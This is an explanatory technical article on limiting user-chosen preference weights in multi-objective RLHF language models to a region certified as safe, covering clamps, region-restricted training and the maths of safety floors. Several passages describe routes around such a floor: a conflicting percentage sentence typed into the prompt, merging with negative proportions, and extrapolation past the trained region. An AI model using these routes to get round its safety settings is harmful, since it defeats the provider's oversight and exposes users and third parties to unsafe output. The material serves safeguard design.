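# Restricting user-set preference weights in language models to a region certified as safe

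## Preference weights and how a model is steered by them

Some language models accept, along with the user's request, a short list of preference weights that set how much each of several goals counts in the answer. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. One user might put 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.2 on a warm tone and 0.3 on safety, while another might want more warmth and less caution from the same model. Without restrictions, a user could also set the safety weight to zero. One proposed safeguard limits users to a region of weights that the developer has tested and certified as safe. Whether this can work depends on how the model uses the weights.

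### From human judgements to a weighted sum

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They pick A half the time when the scores are equal and about 73% of the time when A scores one point higher. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

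A single score hides conflicts between helpfulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A full reply is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to trade the two off privately. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harm data to train a cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, flip the sign of the cost and use it as a safety reward.

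With several reward models in hand, the developer still needs one number to train on. The common choice is the weighted-sum objective: multiply each reward by its preference weight and add. For helpfulness (1), tone (2) and safety (3), the quantity to maximise is

J(π, w) = E[ w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, and E is the average over prompts and the model's own responses. The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have drifted from those of a reference model π₀, usually the model before this training stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that the penalty keeps responses varied and prevents training from optimizing the reward so hard that their quality falls.

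The exact solution to the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃)/β). Training only approximates this, but the formula is a good guide to what a weight does. For example, on a risky prompt, a refusal might score 4 points higher than a full answer on safety, 2 points lower on helpfulness and the same on tone. With weights of 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.2 on tone and 0.3 on safety, the refusal leads by 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. If β is 0.1, its odds against the full answer are e², or about 7, times what they were under π₀. Moving only 0.1 of weight from safety to helpfulness reverses the model's behaviour on this prompt, because the lead becomes −0.4 and the odds are about 55 times lower than under π₀.

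A model's behaviour does not necessarily match the proportions set by its preference weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that a user who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and still get a model that acts differently from what they had in mind. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, show the problem in a toy game where an agent can fish or gather wood. They ran weighted-sum training at weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that one goal dominated, whatever balance was requested.

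The scale of the rewards matters as well, since multiplying a safety reward by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten. Karouzos and Aletras deal with this by standardising each reward within a group of sampled responses before applying the weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train on the raw weighted sum, so a weight of 0.3 on safety may not have the same effect in the two systems.

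The set of all possible preference weights is the weight simplex. For two goals it is a line segment, because fixing one weight fixes the other. For three it is a triangle. At each corner, all the weight is on one goal; along each edge, one goal has no weight; and at the centre, all three have equal weight. Lee and colleagues train on such a triangle, with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as the goals, and evaluate at 13 points on it.

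### Four ways to serve a chosen weight

The simplex contains infinitely many weight settings, but a developer can train only a few models. Four main methods address this, and they differ in what generates the replies when the user picks a setting between two corners of the triangle.

The oldest and most direct method is to train a separate model for each preference weight. The developer fixes w, maximises the weighted sum, and stores the resulting model. Weights between the extremes need their own training runs too, so no model exists for a weight that nobody trained for. The compute required grows with the number of weights. Lee and colleagues needed about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven weightings of two goals with a seven-billion-parameter model.

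Kim and colleagues' method picks a small set of models such that, for every preference weight, at least one model in the set provably comes close to the best achievable weighted sum. The guarantee covers only the sum, and two models can have nearly the same sum even though one is less safe and more helpful than the other.

The second way is a preference-conditioned model, a single network that takes the weights as an input. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt as, for example, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", while He and colleagues put each weight after a marker for its reward. During training, the developer draws many different weights and scores each response by summing its rewards using the weights in its prompt. Moving to a point between two tips changes only the input. Lee and colleagues test their model with a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all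 the weight on helpfulness, it lists game animals. At equal weights, it also gives advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

This method also used the least compute in their comparison, about 9 GPU hours, but its behaviour at a given weight depends on how well training covered that part of the simplex. When they drew weights mostly from the middle, the model still offered a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Control also depends on how the model receives the setting. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model with adjustable risk aversion and found that feeding the setting into some of the network's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it into the prompt.

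The third way, parameter interpolation, starts from one separately trained model per goal. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains these models from a common starting point and then averages them parameter by parameter, using the user's weights as the proportions: θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃. The average is a complete network that can run by itself, although nobody trained it. In experiments it produces sensible text, but this depends on the shared starting point, and Rame and colleagues note that the method fails for networks trained from scratch.

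The last method combines the specialists as they generate text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) run all the specialists at each step, raise each one's probabilities to the power of its preference weight, multiply the results for each token, and choose the token with the highest product. A point between two tips is then a rule for merging the outputs of several networks, not a network itself, so the provider has to keep every specialist loaded.

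The rule follows from the exact solution above. If each specialist has the form π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β), the weighted product has the form π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃)/β), which is the optimum for w. The match holds when the specialists are perfectly trained and the product is taken over whole responses. Choosing token by token approximates it, and a small change in the weights can abruptly change which token is chosen. Suppose a helpfulness specialist gives "Sure" nine times the probability of "Sorry" as the first token, and a safety specialist does the reverse. Raising the safety weight from 0.49 to 0.51 then changes the reply's first word from "Sure" to "Sorry".

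### Two meanings of "weight space"

Engineers also call a network's parameters its weights, so "weight space" has two meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for the simplex of preference weights, the two or three numbers that a user picks. Rame and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, use it for the space of network parameters, which has billions of dimensions. A certified region of preference weights lies in the first space. The two spaces are easy to confuse because the phrase "a mixture of two safe points" makes sense in both.

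How the model's parameters change as the user moves across the triangle depends on how the provider serves the weights. If the provider trains a separate network for each weight setting, the user switches between networks, and nothing in the method puts the network for a middle weight halfway between the other two. If the model reads the weights from the prompt, its parameters are the same across the whole triangle. Decoding-time combination also leaves the specialists' parameters unchanged, and the mixture has no location of its own in parameter space. Only parameter interpolation reproduces the triangle in parameter space, with a specialist at each corner and the exact average of two specialists' parameters at the midpoint of each edge.

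Even then, the match is only one of position. Rame and colleagues use separate symbols for the mixing proportion, λ, and the weight a developer would put on a reward in training, μ. A provider can set the two equal or choose λ by testing, and these methods can produce different networks for the same "0.3 on safety". Karouzos and Aletras link the two more closely in LambdaMix, which adds one small trainable module per goal to a frozen model. A single list of preference weights both mixes the modules and weights the rewards in training, so the in-between mixtures are themselves trained.

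Evidence about one steering method therefore doesn't automatically apply to another. An experiment that averages two safe networks is directly relevant to a product that serves averaged networks, but applying its results to a prompt-conditioned model requires a further argument.

### Safety values, regions and corners

The user sets the preference weight on safety, but how safe the model is at that setting has to be measured. The safety value S(w) is the average safety score of the model's responses to a fixed collection of prompts when it runs at preference weights w. The score might come from a safety reward model, or it might be 1 for a response that a judge accepts as safe and 0 otherwise. The safety threshold, τ, is the lowest value of S(w) that the developer will accept.

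In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues maximise helpfulness under a limit on average cost. Their training procedure keeps adjusting a multiplier on that cost, which acts as the weight on safety, according to whether the model exceeds the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the limit as "a predefined safety threshold", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the same problem with the KL penalty included. A user-set preference weight, by contrast, is fixed in advance and the result depends on it, so somebody has to measure S(w).

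S(w) is an average, so it can be high even when some responses are unsafe. Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint on every response, but judged it hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the mean instead. Liu and colleagues object that very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. If 99 responses score 1 and one scores −20, the average is still 0.79. Scoring each response as safe or unsafe prevents this kind of offsetting, but it counts a mild lapse and a catastrophic one the same.

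The permitted region is the part of the simplex from which users may choose. The simplest rule is a safety floor, which is a minimum preference weight on safety. With a floor of 0.3 and weights in the order helpfulness, tone, safety, the region is a smaller triangle with corners at (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0, 1). Every other point in the region is a mixture of these corners. For example, mixing half of the first corner, a fifth of the second and three tenths of the third gives (0.35, 0.14, 0.51). The interior, in the loose sense used here, is every point in the region except the corners, including the other points along the edges.

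Testing the three corners would show whether every setting is safe if the model were never less safe at a mixture than at the least safe of the corners it combines. The definitions don't guarantee this. The corners could have safety values of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.99 while some point between them has 0.80.

Measured safety does not always rise when its weight does. Karouzos and Aletras tested several models at eleven weight settings, in steps of 0.1, and counted reversals, which are steps where a goal's weight went up and its score went down. On one nine-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix had no reversals in harmlessness, while a version that took its weights from the prompt had two in ten steps, and three in helpfulness. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise, since each score averages a single response per test prompt, but a developer who tested only the lowest and highest weights would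 have missed them all.

The other question is how to verify that a region is safe. A developer can test only finitely many weights on finitely many prompts, and the model's responses vary from one run to the next. The aim is a certificate stating that S(w) meets the threshold at every weight in the region, along with its error probability and assumptions. Even a single setting is hard to certify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its own constraint.

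Certifying a whole region also requires a limit on how fast behaviour can change between the tested points. Liu and colleagues prove such a result for their risk dial, which runs over a bounded interval. If the model is within ε of the best achievable score at every grid point, then it is within ε + 2Lh everywhere on the interval, where h is the largest gap in the grid and L is a constant that limits how fast the scores can change. A finer grid shrinks the second term, but the bound still depends on what value of L the developer can justify.

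## Proposals for limiting which weights users may choose

A provider can limit users' preference weights by checking each request and changing any weights that fall outside the permitted region, or by training the model only on weights inside it. Both approaches need an exact description of the region, which is easy to write for a safety floor.

### A fixed floor

Call the floor η (eta). A user who must put at least η on safety has 1 − η left to divide among all the goals, including more safety. Every permitted setting therefore has the form

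w = η · s + (1 − η) · v

where s puts all the weight on safety and v is any point of the full weight simplex. This makes the permitted region a copy of the whole simplex, shrunk by a factor of 1 − η towards the safety corner. Its corners come from letting v be each corner of the full simplex in turn, so each has η on safety plus the remaining 1 − η on a single goal. With η = 0.3, for example, the helpfulness corner is again (0.7, 0, 0.3).

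The same floor rules out a larger share of the possible weights as the number of goals grows. With three goals, a floor of 0.3 leaves a triangle with 0.7² = 49% of the original area. With five goals, it leaves 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the original volume. The remaining region still has only one corner per goal, which helps a developer who hopes to test only the corners.

A developer can also set minimum weights for several goals at once. Suppose safety must get at least 0.3, and helpfulness at least 0.1 so that nobody can pick a model rewarded only for caution. Users then have 0.6 left to distribute, and the corners of the region are (0.7, 0, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0, 0.9). As long as the minimums add up to less than one, the region is again a smaller simplex.

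How large η must be depends on the scale of the rewards and on the KL penalty, so 0.3 is only an example here.

### Changing a request at run time

A user might ask for weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.2 on tone and 0.1 on safety when the minimum safety weight is 0.3. The provider could reject the request with an error message or adjust it to the nearest allowed weights. If it adjusts the request, it needs a rule for choosing those weights, and several rules are reasonable.

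Rescaling raises the safety weight to 0.3 and shrinks the other weights in proportion. Helpfulness and tone summed to 0.9 and must now sum to 0.7, so the provider multiplies each by 0.7/0.9. The weights become about (0.54, 0.16, 0.30), and helpfulness still counts 3.5 times as much as tone. Rescaling leaves a request unchanged if it already complies.

Remapping treats the user's request as the point v in the formula above. The provider multiplies the request by 0.7 and adds 0.3 to safety, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.49, 0.14, 0.37). This changes every request except one for pure safety, including requests that broke no rule. Someone who asks for (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gets (0.28, 0.14, 0.58), a much more cautious setting than they chose.

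A provider could also choose the permitted weights closest to the user's request in straight-line distance. This method subtracts equal amounts from the weights on helpfulness and tone, so it can reduce a small weight to zero.

| Request (helpfulness, tone, safety) | Rescaling | Nearest point | Remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.54, 0.16, 0.30) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.49, 0.14, 0.37) |
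| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.63, 0.07, 0.30) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | (0.63, 0.07, 0.30) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | unchanged | unchanged | (0.28, 0.14, 0.58) |

Rescaling preserves the user's choice where possible, but moving a safety slider between 0 and 0.3 has no effect. Remapping makes the slider work over its full length, but the model receives different weights from the ones the user sets. To get (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), a user would have to request about (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), which seems to give safety very little weight. The provider can avoid this confusion by showing the converted weights.

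All three rules produce only weights in the permitted region, so one certificate covers them all. But they distribute users differently across that region. Rescaling moves every request below the floor to the edge where the safety weight is exactly 0.3 and the model is probably least safe. Remapping never gives a lower safety weight than rescaling, and usually gives a higher one.

A clamp also has to control every route by which weights reach the model. Lee and colleagues state the weights in a sentence in the prompt. A clamp on the settings field would correct that sentence, but the user could still type a second one, with different percentages, into the question. The developer would have to test whether the model would follow it. Users can't override the weights this way when the provider's own software uses them to average networks or to combine their outputs.

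The closest published method to a run-time clamp is *MATO* (2026), which adjusts the user's weights while the model is writing. It keeps a running score for each goal, raises the weights of neglected goals and lowers those of dominant ones. A separate parameter controls how far the weights may drift from those the user requested. If a response is scoring well on safety and badly on tone, the adjustment can take weight away from safety, and the drift parameter does not set a minimum safety weight. A provider that used such a method with a floor would have to apply the clamp after each adjustment, because weights that met the floor at the start of a response could later fall below it.

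### Training only inside the region

A clamp leaves the model unchanged. If the developer trained it on the whole simplex, training rewarded it for disregarding safety whenever the safety weight was zero, and that behaviour remains in the network. A bug in the settings code or a leaked copy of the network could expose it.

Developers normally train models on the full range of preference weights. Lee and colleagues describe the standard objective as an average over a distribution that covers the whole simplex. One method they review, Panacea, samples the simplex uniformly but gives extra probability to the corners. A safety floor would rule out every corner except pure safety, so Panacea puts extra training into settings that users could never select.

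Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, discuss the danger of leftover behaviour in a very different setting, an agent moving around a small simulated grid. An inner controller has learned to act on weights for achievement, energy and safety, and an outer network picks those weights at each step to help the agent survive longer. They warn that the outer network can use any skill the controller has learned, including unsafe ones. A mild form of this appeared in their experiments. The outer network sometimes chose energy-heavy weights when there was no battery left to collect, because the controller's behaviour in those unfamiliar states happened to prolong survival.

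To avoid this, a developer can train only on permitted weights. This requires only a small change for a preference-conditioned model. The developer draws v from the usual distribution, converts it to w with the formula for the floor, and uses w in both the prompt and the reward. For parameter interpolation, the developer can train one specialist at each corner of the permitted region, instead of one per goal, and mix them in the proportions given by v.

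Bone Soups, another method that Lee and colleagues review, comes close to the second version. It trains its specialists at skewed weights, such as β and 1 − β, and corrects for the skew when it merges them. The method is meant to improve trade-offs, however, and the correction could undo a floor on the safety weight. Suppose one specialist trains at 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the other at 0.3 and 0.7. Merging them in proportions of 1.75 and −0.75 gives average weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety. To keep merged models inside the region, the provider must therefore rule out negative proportions as well as train the specialists inside it.

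Few papers deliberately narrow the range of training weights, and the known example does not concern safety. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) builds datasets of simulated robots acting under many preferences. It leaves out preferences that the robot cannot satisfy, such as all running and no jumping. It also favours settings with competing goals over settings that concentrate on a single goal.

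The best available evidence on what a region-trained model would do if an out-of-range request reached it also comes from robots. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took recorded behaviour from six simulated robot environments and removed the recordings at both ends of the preference range. Several models were trained on the rest and then given the missing preferences. A model that simply imitated the recordings performed very poorly and didn't match the requested preferences. Another kept working, but most of its behaviour didn't fit the requested preferences. The paper's own model, which plans movements with the diffusion technique used in image generators, tended to fall back on the nearest preference it had seen in training.

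That last outcome would be ideal for a safety floor, because the model's behaviour would in effect stay within its trained range. Yuan and colleagues regarded it as a defect, so they trained an add-on network to learn how behaviour shifts with the preference, and used it to push the model past the range of its data. This extended the range slightly at both ends. Applying the same technique to a language model trained only on the safe region would be a way to bypass the floor.

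In all six environments, the full model deviated further from the predicted best performance when the preferences missing from the training data lay beyond the ends of the range than when they lay in gaps inside it. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the measured deviation was about eleven times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests remove different recordings, but the results give developers little reason to trust the model's behaviour outside the trained region.

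A language model may behave differently from a robot controller, which receives a preference only as a number. The language model has already learned from its training text what a sentence such as "Be 0% harmless" means. Even if it is then trained only on safety weights above 0.3, it might still act on the sentence's ordinary meaning, so a region-trained model also needs a clamp.

Combining a clamp with region-restricted training is less flexible than using a clamp alone. With only a clamp, the provider can change the floor η in an afternoon or set it separately for each customer. With a region-trained model, the provider can raise η just as easily but must train the model further to lower it. Region-restricted training also removes only the reward for disregarding safety, so harmful capabilities the model had before this stage of training may remain.

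### A floor that depends on the situation

One number for every situation is crude. A floor high enough for questions about drug doses may be needlessly strict for someone editing a crime novel. Liu, Tan and colleagues suggest a context-dependent floor, which they write as

w_safe ≥ η(s)

where s is the agent's current state. The minimum rises or falls with the circumstances, so the agent can keep adapting its priorities without ever dropping safety altogether. They also propose "acceptable ranges" for safety-critical weights, along with logs of how the weights change, alarms for sudden shifts and a fallback when the agent enters unfamiliar territory. A range adds a ceiling to the floor. In the three-goal example, keeping the safety weight between 0.3 and 0.8 cuts off the tip of the triangle and leaves a region with four corners.

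Both ideas appear in an appendix on ethics and risk, as suggestions for later systems. They are untested, even in the grid world used for the rest of the work, where a network rather than a human user sets the weights.

Such a floor would often have changed the weights in the grid-world experiment. Across 100 test episodes, the outer network set weights in 1,478 states. The nearest reference setting put all the weight on energy in 568 of them and all of it on achievement in 186, so safety had little or no weight in about half of the states. A floor of 0.3 would have overridden the network in most of those cases, but nobody knows how much that would have shortened survival or how many dangerous moves it would have prevented.

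In a language model, the "state" would be the conversation, and some component would have to read it and set the floor. If that component mistakes a real overdose question for a scene in a novel, the user gets the lower floor meant for fiction. The developer would also have to certify each type of conversation separately, by measuring S on prompts of that type and showing that S(w) meets the threshold at every weight allowed there, because a single average over mixed prompts could hide failures on the dangerous ones.

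Explicit minimums for a safety weight appear to be rare in published work, and this short appendix passage is the clearest example. Much more has been written about why user choice should be limited than about how to design the limit.

### Who should set the limit, and on what

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework with three tiers of rules. The first tier sets fixed restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence, and the model provider must enforce them. In the second tier, the model provider or a company that builds an application on the model adds its own rules. The user's preferences form the third tier, and no tier may override the one above it. For example, a user might be allowed to choose a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one.

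Part of this can be done by setting minimum weights, or floors. The model provider could set a floor of 0.3, an application for schools could raise it to 0.5, and pupils could choose freely above that. The region for pupils lies inside the region for everyone else, so a certificate for the larger region also covers the smaller one, provided the pupils' prompts resemble the ones used in testing.

The first tier doesn't translate in this way. It forbids particular kinds of response, whereas a floor only increases the penalty for an unsafe one. At the corner (0.7, 0, 0.3), a response that gains one point of helpfulness can lose up to 2.3 points of safety and still have a higher weighted sum. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) object to this kind of exchange in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They argue that a weighted sum is suitable only when the goals can legitimately be traded against each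 other, and that a useful answer doesn't make a breach of privacy acceptable. In their view, some goals should act as hard constraints in some contexts, and the system must first work out which constraints apply.

This is a strong objection to using a floor as the only safeguard. A provider can answer part of it by keeping a separate block on forbidden content and using the floor for matters of degree, such as how readily the model adds warnings. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT already blocked some unsafe requests. Such blocks act on requests or responses and don't change the weighting of goals inside the model, so a user setting that adjusts the strictness of a content filter isn't a preference weight, even if the provider sets a minimum for it.

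*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes a test for which behaviours users may adjust. Users could freely adjust behaviour that mainly affects themselves, such as tone, length, format and level of expertise. Sensitive and value-laden topics would need extra safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties would have to stay the same for everyone.

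Read strictly, this rules out a safety dial, since safety would vary from user to user even above a floor. A looser reading treats the safety threshold as the universal standard, so users could choose extra caution but never go below the threshold. The floor satisfies this version only if S(w) meets the threshold everywhere in the region, so the ethical case for the dial depends on the certificate. Gârbacea's list also suggests that safety shouldn't be the only goal with a minimum. If accuracy is one of the weighted goals, a user could give it too little weight in favour of tone unless it has a floor too.

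These proposals leave the choice of limit to governments, companies or public deliberation. Kirk and colleagues say they have no complete set of principles for deciding what goes in which tier. Another approach derives the limit from what all users already accept. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) assumes that each person's reward combines a personal part with a shared penalty K for anything unsafe. It proves that, for courses of action with L steps, every user ranks every safe course above every unsafe one if K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward or penalty at any one step.

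The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the unsafe course earns the largest personal reward at every step and the safe course incurs the largest personal penalty. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the gap between their total personal rewards is 20, so K must be above 20. Under these conditions, a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd will also rank safe courses above unsafe ones, without the developer having to write down what counts as unsafe.

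Lin and Brown found that when one group of simulated users supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model still assigned higher reward to safe behaviour, but also to behaviour that served that group's personal goals. They therefore recommend learning a set of behaviours that the crowd finds acceptable and building new behaviours from them, instead of adding the crowd's reward to another objective. Most of their tests use simulated control tasks, and one preliminary test uses a task in the style of a language model.

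Unanimity is also a fragile basis for a floor. The proof assumes that everyone shares the same safety constraints and cares about them strongly enough. If even one user is indifferent to a certain harm, a rule that required full agreement would drop the protection against it. It also matters whose agreement is counted. Kirk and colleagues point out that feedback for language models typically came from fewer than 100 workers, most of them in the United States. Agreement in such a group might reflect a shared background more than a universal standard.

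### Who may leave the region

Some people have good reasons to go below the floor. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a sample of Nipah virus, which could be dangerous coming from a member of the public but routine coming from a vaccine researcher. In the paper's scheme, the provider checks a professional's credentials and then loads a version of the model that refuses less often in the approved field. That version stays on the provider's servers, and the professional can only send it requests.

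The permission covers one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity, but a single safety weight applies to every field. If the provider let the vaccine researcher lower the weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the model could become less careful about weapons, fraud and self-harm as well as viruses. To grant narrower exceptions through preference weights, a provider would need a separate safety goal, with its own floor, for each field.

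Under the three tiers of Kirk and colleagues, an organisation can waive its own rules, but neither the application provider nor the user can waive the fixed restrictions at the top. The certificate also does not cover exceptions, because the developer tested only the permitted region. Before offering a lower floor to approved professionals, the provider would have to choose a threshold for that group and test the extra settings on the kinds of requests its members are likely to make.

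## Theory of how much protection a minimum safety weight gives

A minimum safety weight ensures that safety counts in the weighted sum, but the other goals can still outweigh it if an unsafe response gains enough on them to make up for the safety it loses.

### A weight sets an exchange rate

Suppose there are two goals, with weight w on safety and 1 − w on helpfulness. For one prompt, compare an unsafe response with the best safe one. The unsafe response gains G points of helpfulness and loses L points of safety, so its weighted sum is higher by

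(1 − w)G − wL

This is positive, and the weighted sum prefers the unsafe response, whenever

w < G/(G + L)

If G and L are both 1, the safety weight must be at least 0.5 to keep the unsafe response from scoring higher. If the unsafe response gains G = 4 points and loses L = 1, the weight must be at least 0.8. With the weight at a floor of 0.6, the safe response scores higher in the first case, but the unsafe one scores higher in the second, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point.

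At a safety weight of w, one point of safety is therefore worth w/(1 − w) points of helpfulness, which is one point at a weight of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. This ratio is finite at every weight below 1, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can always offset a given loss of safety.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider the weights "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe", which by the formula mean accepting any unsafe response that gains more than two thirds of a point of helpfulness for each point of safety it loses. Few users could know how often such responses arise, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't depend on users supplying weights at all.

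With more than two goals, a user can put all the weight not reserved for safety on whichever goal rewards unsafe behaviour most. For example, a reply that praises a user's dangerous plan might gain 1 point on helpfulness and 4 on warmth. The bound still holds if G is the largest gain on any single goal, so the safety floor in this example has to be 0.8, even though 0.5 would be enough if helpfulness were the only other goal.

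### The bound depends on the units

Suppose the developer doubles every helpfulness score. The responses and people's judgments of them stay the same, but a gain of 1 point is now a gain of 2. With L still at 1, the bound rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, so a floor of 0.6, which was high enough before, is now too low. Multiplying the original scores by ten would raise the bound to 0.91. A floor is therefore meaningful only once the developer has fixed the scale of every reward, and it needs checking again whenever a new reward model replaces an old one.

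The usual way of fitting reward models gives scores a unit, but that unit measures agreement between people. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) fits each goal's reward to its own set of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, so a four-point gap on any goal means that about 98% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. A subtle error in a drug dose that splits annotators therefore loses fewer points than a rude reply that nearly everyone ranks below a polite one, although the error could do far more damage.

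Another option is to give all rewards the same range. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) choose among system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) by a weighted sum of utility and safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A response can therefore gain at most 1 point of utility, but a violation may lower the safety score only slightly. If a violation raises utility by 1 and lowers safety by 0.1, the safety weight must be at least 0.91 to prevent it.

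Karouzos and Aletras standardise rewards within each group of sampled responses, so the reward units vary from prompt to prompt. If the responses to one prompt are about equally safe, dividing by their small spread magnifies minor differences. If one response to another prompt is extremely unsafe, it widens the spread and shrinks the gaps among the others. The same safety weight then sets different exchange rates on the two prompts.

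### What the KL penalty changes

The bound shows which response has the higher weighted sum, but a model trained with a KL penalty doesn't always produce that response. Training instead steers it towards probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(score/β), the exact solution given earlier, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves is the only one. Dividing the unsafe response's probability by the safe one's gives the odds between them:

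odds after training = reference odds × exp(((1 − w)G − wL)/β)

With G = L = 1 and β = 0.1, a safety weight of 0.6 gives an exponent of (0.4 − 0.6)/0.1 = −2, so training multiplies the odds of the unsafe response by about 0.14. At a weight of 0.4, the exponent is +2 and the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model gives the unsafe response 1% of the time and the safe one otherwise, the trained model gives the unsafe response about 0.14% of the time at a weight of 0.6 and about 7% of the time at 0.4.

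At a weight of 0.5, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Meeting the bound therefore only ensures that training doesn't make the unsafe response more likely relative to the safe one. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the unsafe response would still have a probability of about 12% at a safety weight of 0.6.

A stronger KL penalty (larger β) reduces the protection that a given floor provides. With L = 1 and β = 1, a safety weight of 0.6 multiplies the odds by only 0.82. Putting all the weight on safety multiplies them by exp(−L/β), which is 0.37 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. A developer who certifies a floor at one value of β therefore can't assume that it gives the same protection at another.

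The probability of the unsafe response never reaches zero if the reference model gives it any chance, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result and treats it as an advantage, since it prevents training from collapsing onto a few outputs. For a safety floor it is a drawback, because a response with a probability of 0.14% has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

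Li, Ju and Shroff point out that language models normally give every token a positive probability, but that masking or filtering can remove some options. A provider that wants to rule out a response completely has to use masking or filtering, because no finite rewards and weights can reduce its probability to zero while the KL penalty applies.

### When a floor does work

A minimum safety weight can keep the probability of unsafe responses low if the gains from unsafe behaviour are bounded, every violation lowers safety by at least a set amount, and the reward scales are fixed.

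To see why, let A be a set of good safe responses to a prompt, such as refusals that offer useful alternatives. Suppose that, compared with anything in A, every unsafe response gains at most G on any other goal and loses at least L on safety. If P₀ stands for probabilities under the reference model, then at every safety weight of η or more, the ideal trained model satisfies

P(unsafe) ≤ [P₀(unsafe)/P₀(A)] × exp(((1 − η)G − ηL)/β)

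This follows from applying the odds formula to the highest-scoring unsafe response and the lowest-scoring member of A. Suppose the reference model gives unsafe responses 20% of the time and responses in A 10% of the time, with G = L = 1 and β = 0.1. A floor of 0.6 then guarantees an unsafe share of at most 27%, a limit above the reference model's 20%. A floor of 0.8 guarantees at most 0.5%.

Bounded gains are the easiest condition to meet. If every reward lies between −R and R, no response can gain more than 2R. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes such bounds, as do Li, Ju and Shroff. A developer can impose them by clipping the rewards.

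A minimum loss is harder to guarantee. The cost model in Safe RLHF scores harmful and harmless responses on opposite sides of zero, but a barely harmful response might differ from a barely harmless one by only 0.02 points. If the possible gain were 2 points, the minimum safety weight would have to be 0.99, leaving users almost no range of weights to choose from.

Scoring safety as 1 or 0 creates a gap, because every response judged unsafe scores one point lower on safety than every response judged safe. With gains of up to 2 points, the bound is 0.67. The developer needs a floor above 0.67 to make violations rare. How far above depends on β and the reference model.

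### The weight behind a limit

A developer can also start from the result they want, such as the limit on average cost in Safe RLHF. If the limit is d, the standard method is to subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, the multiplier:

maximise E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

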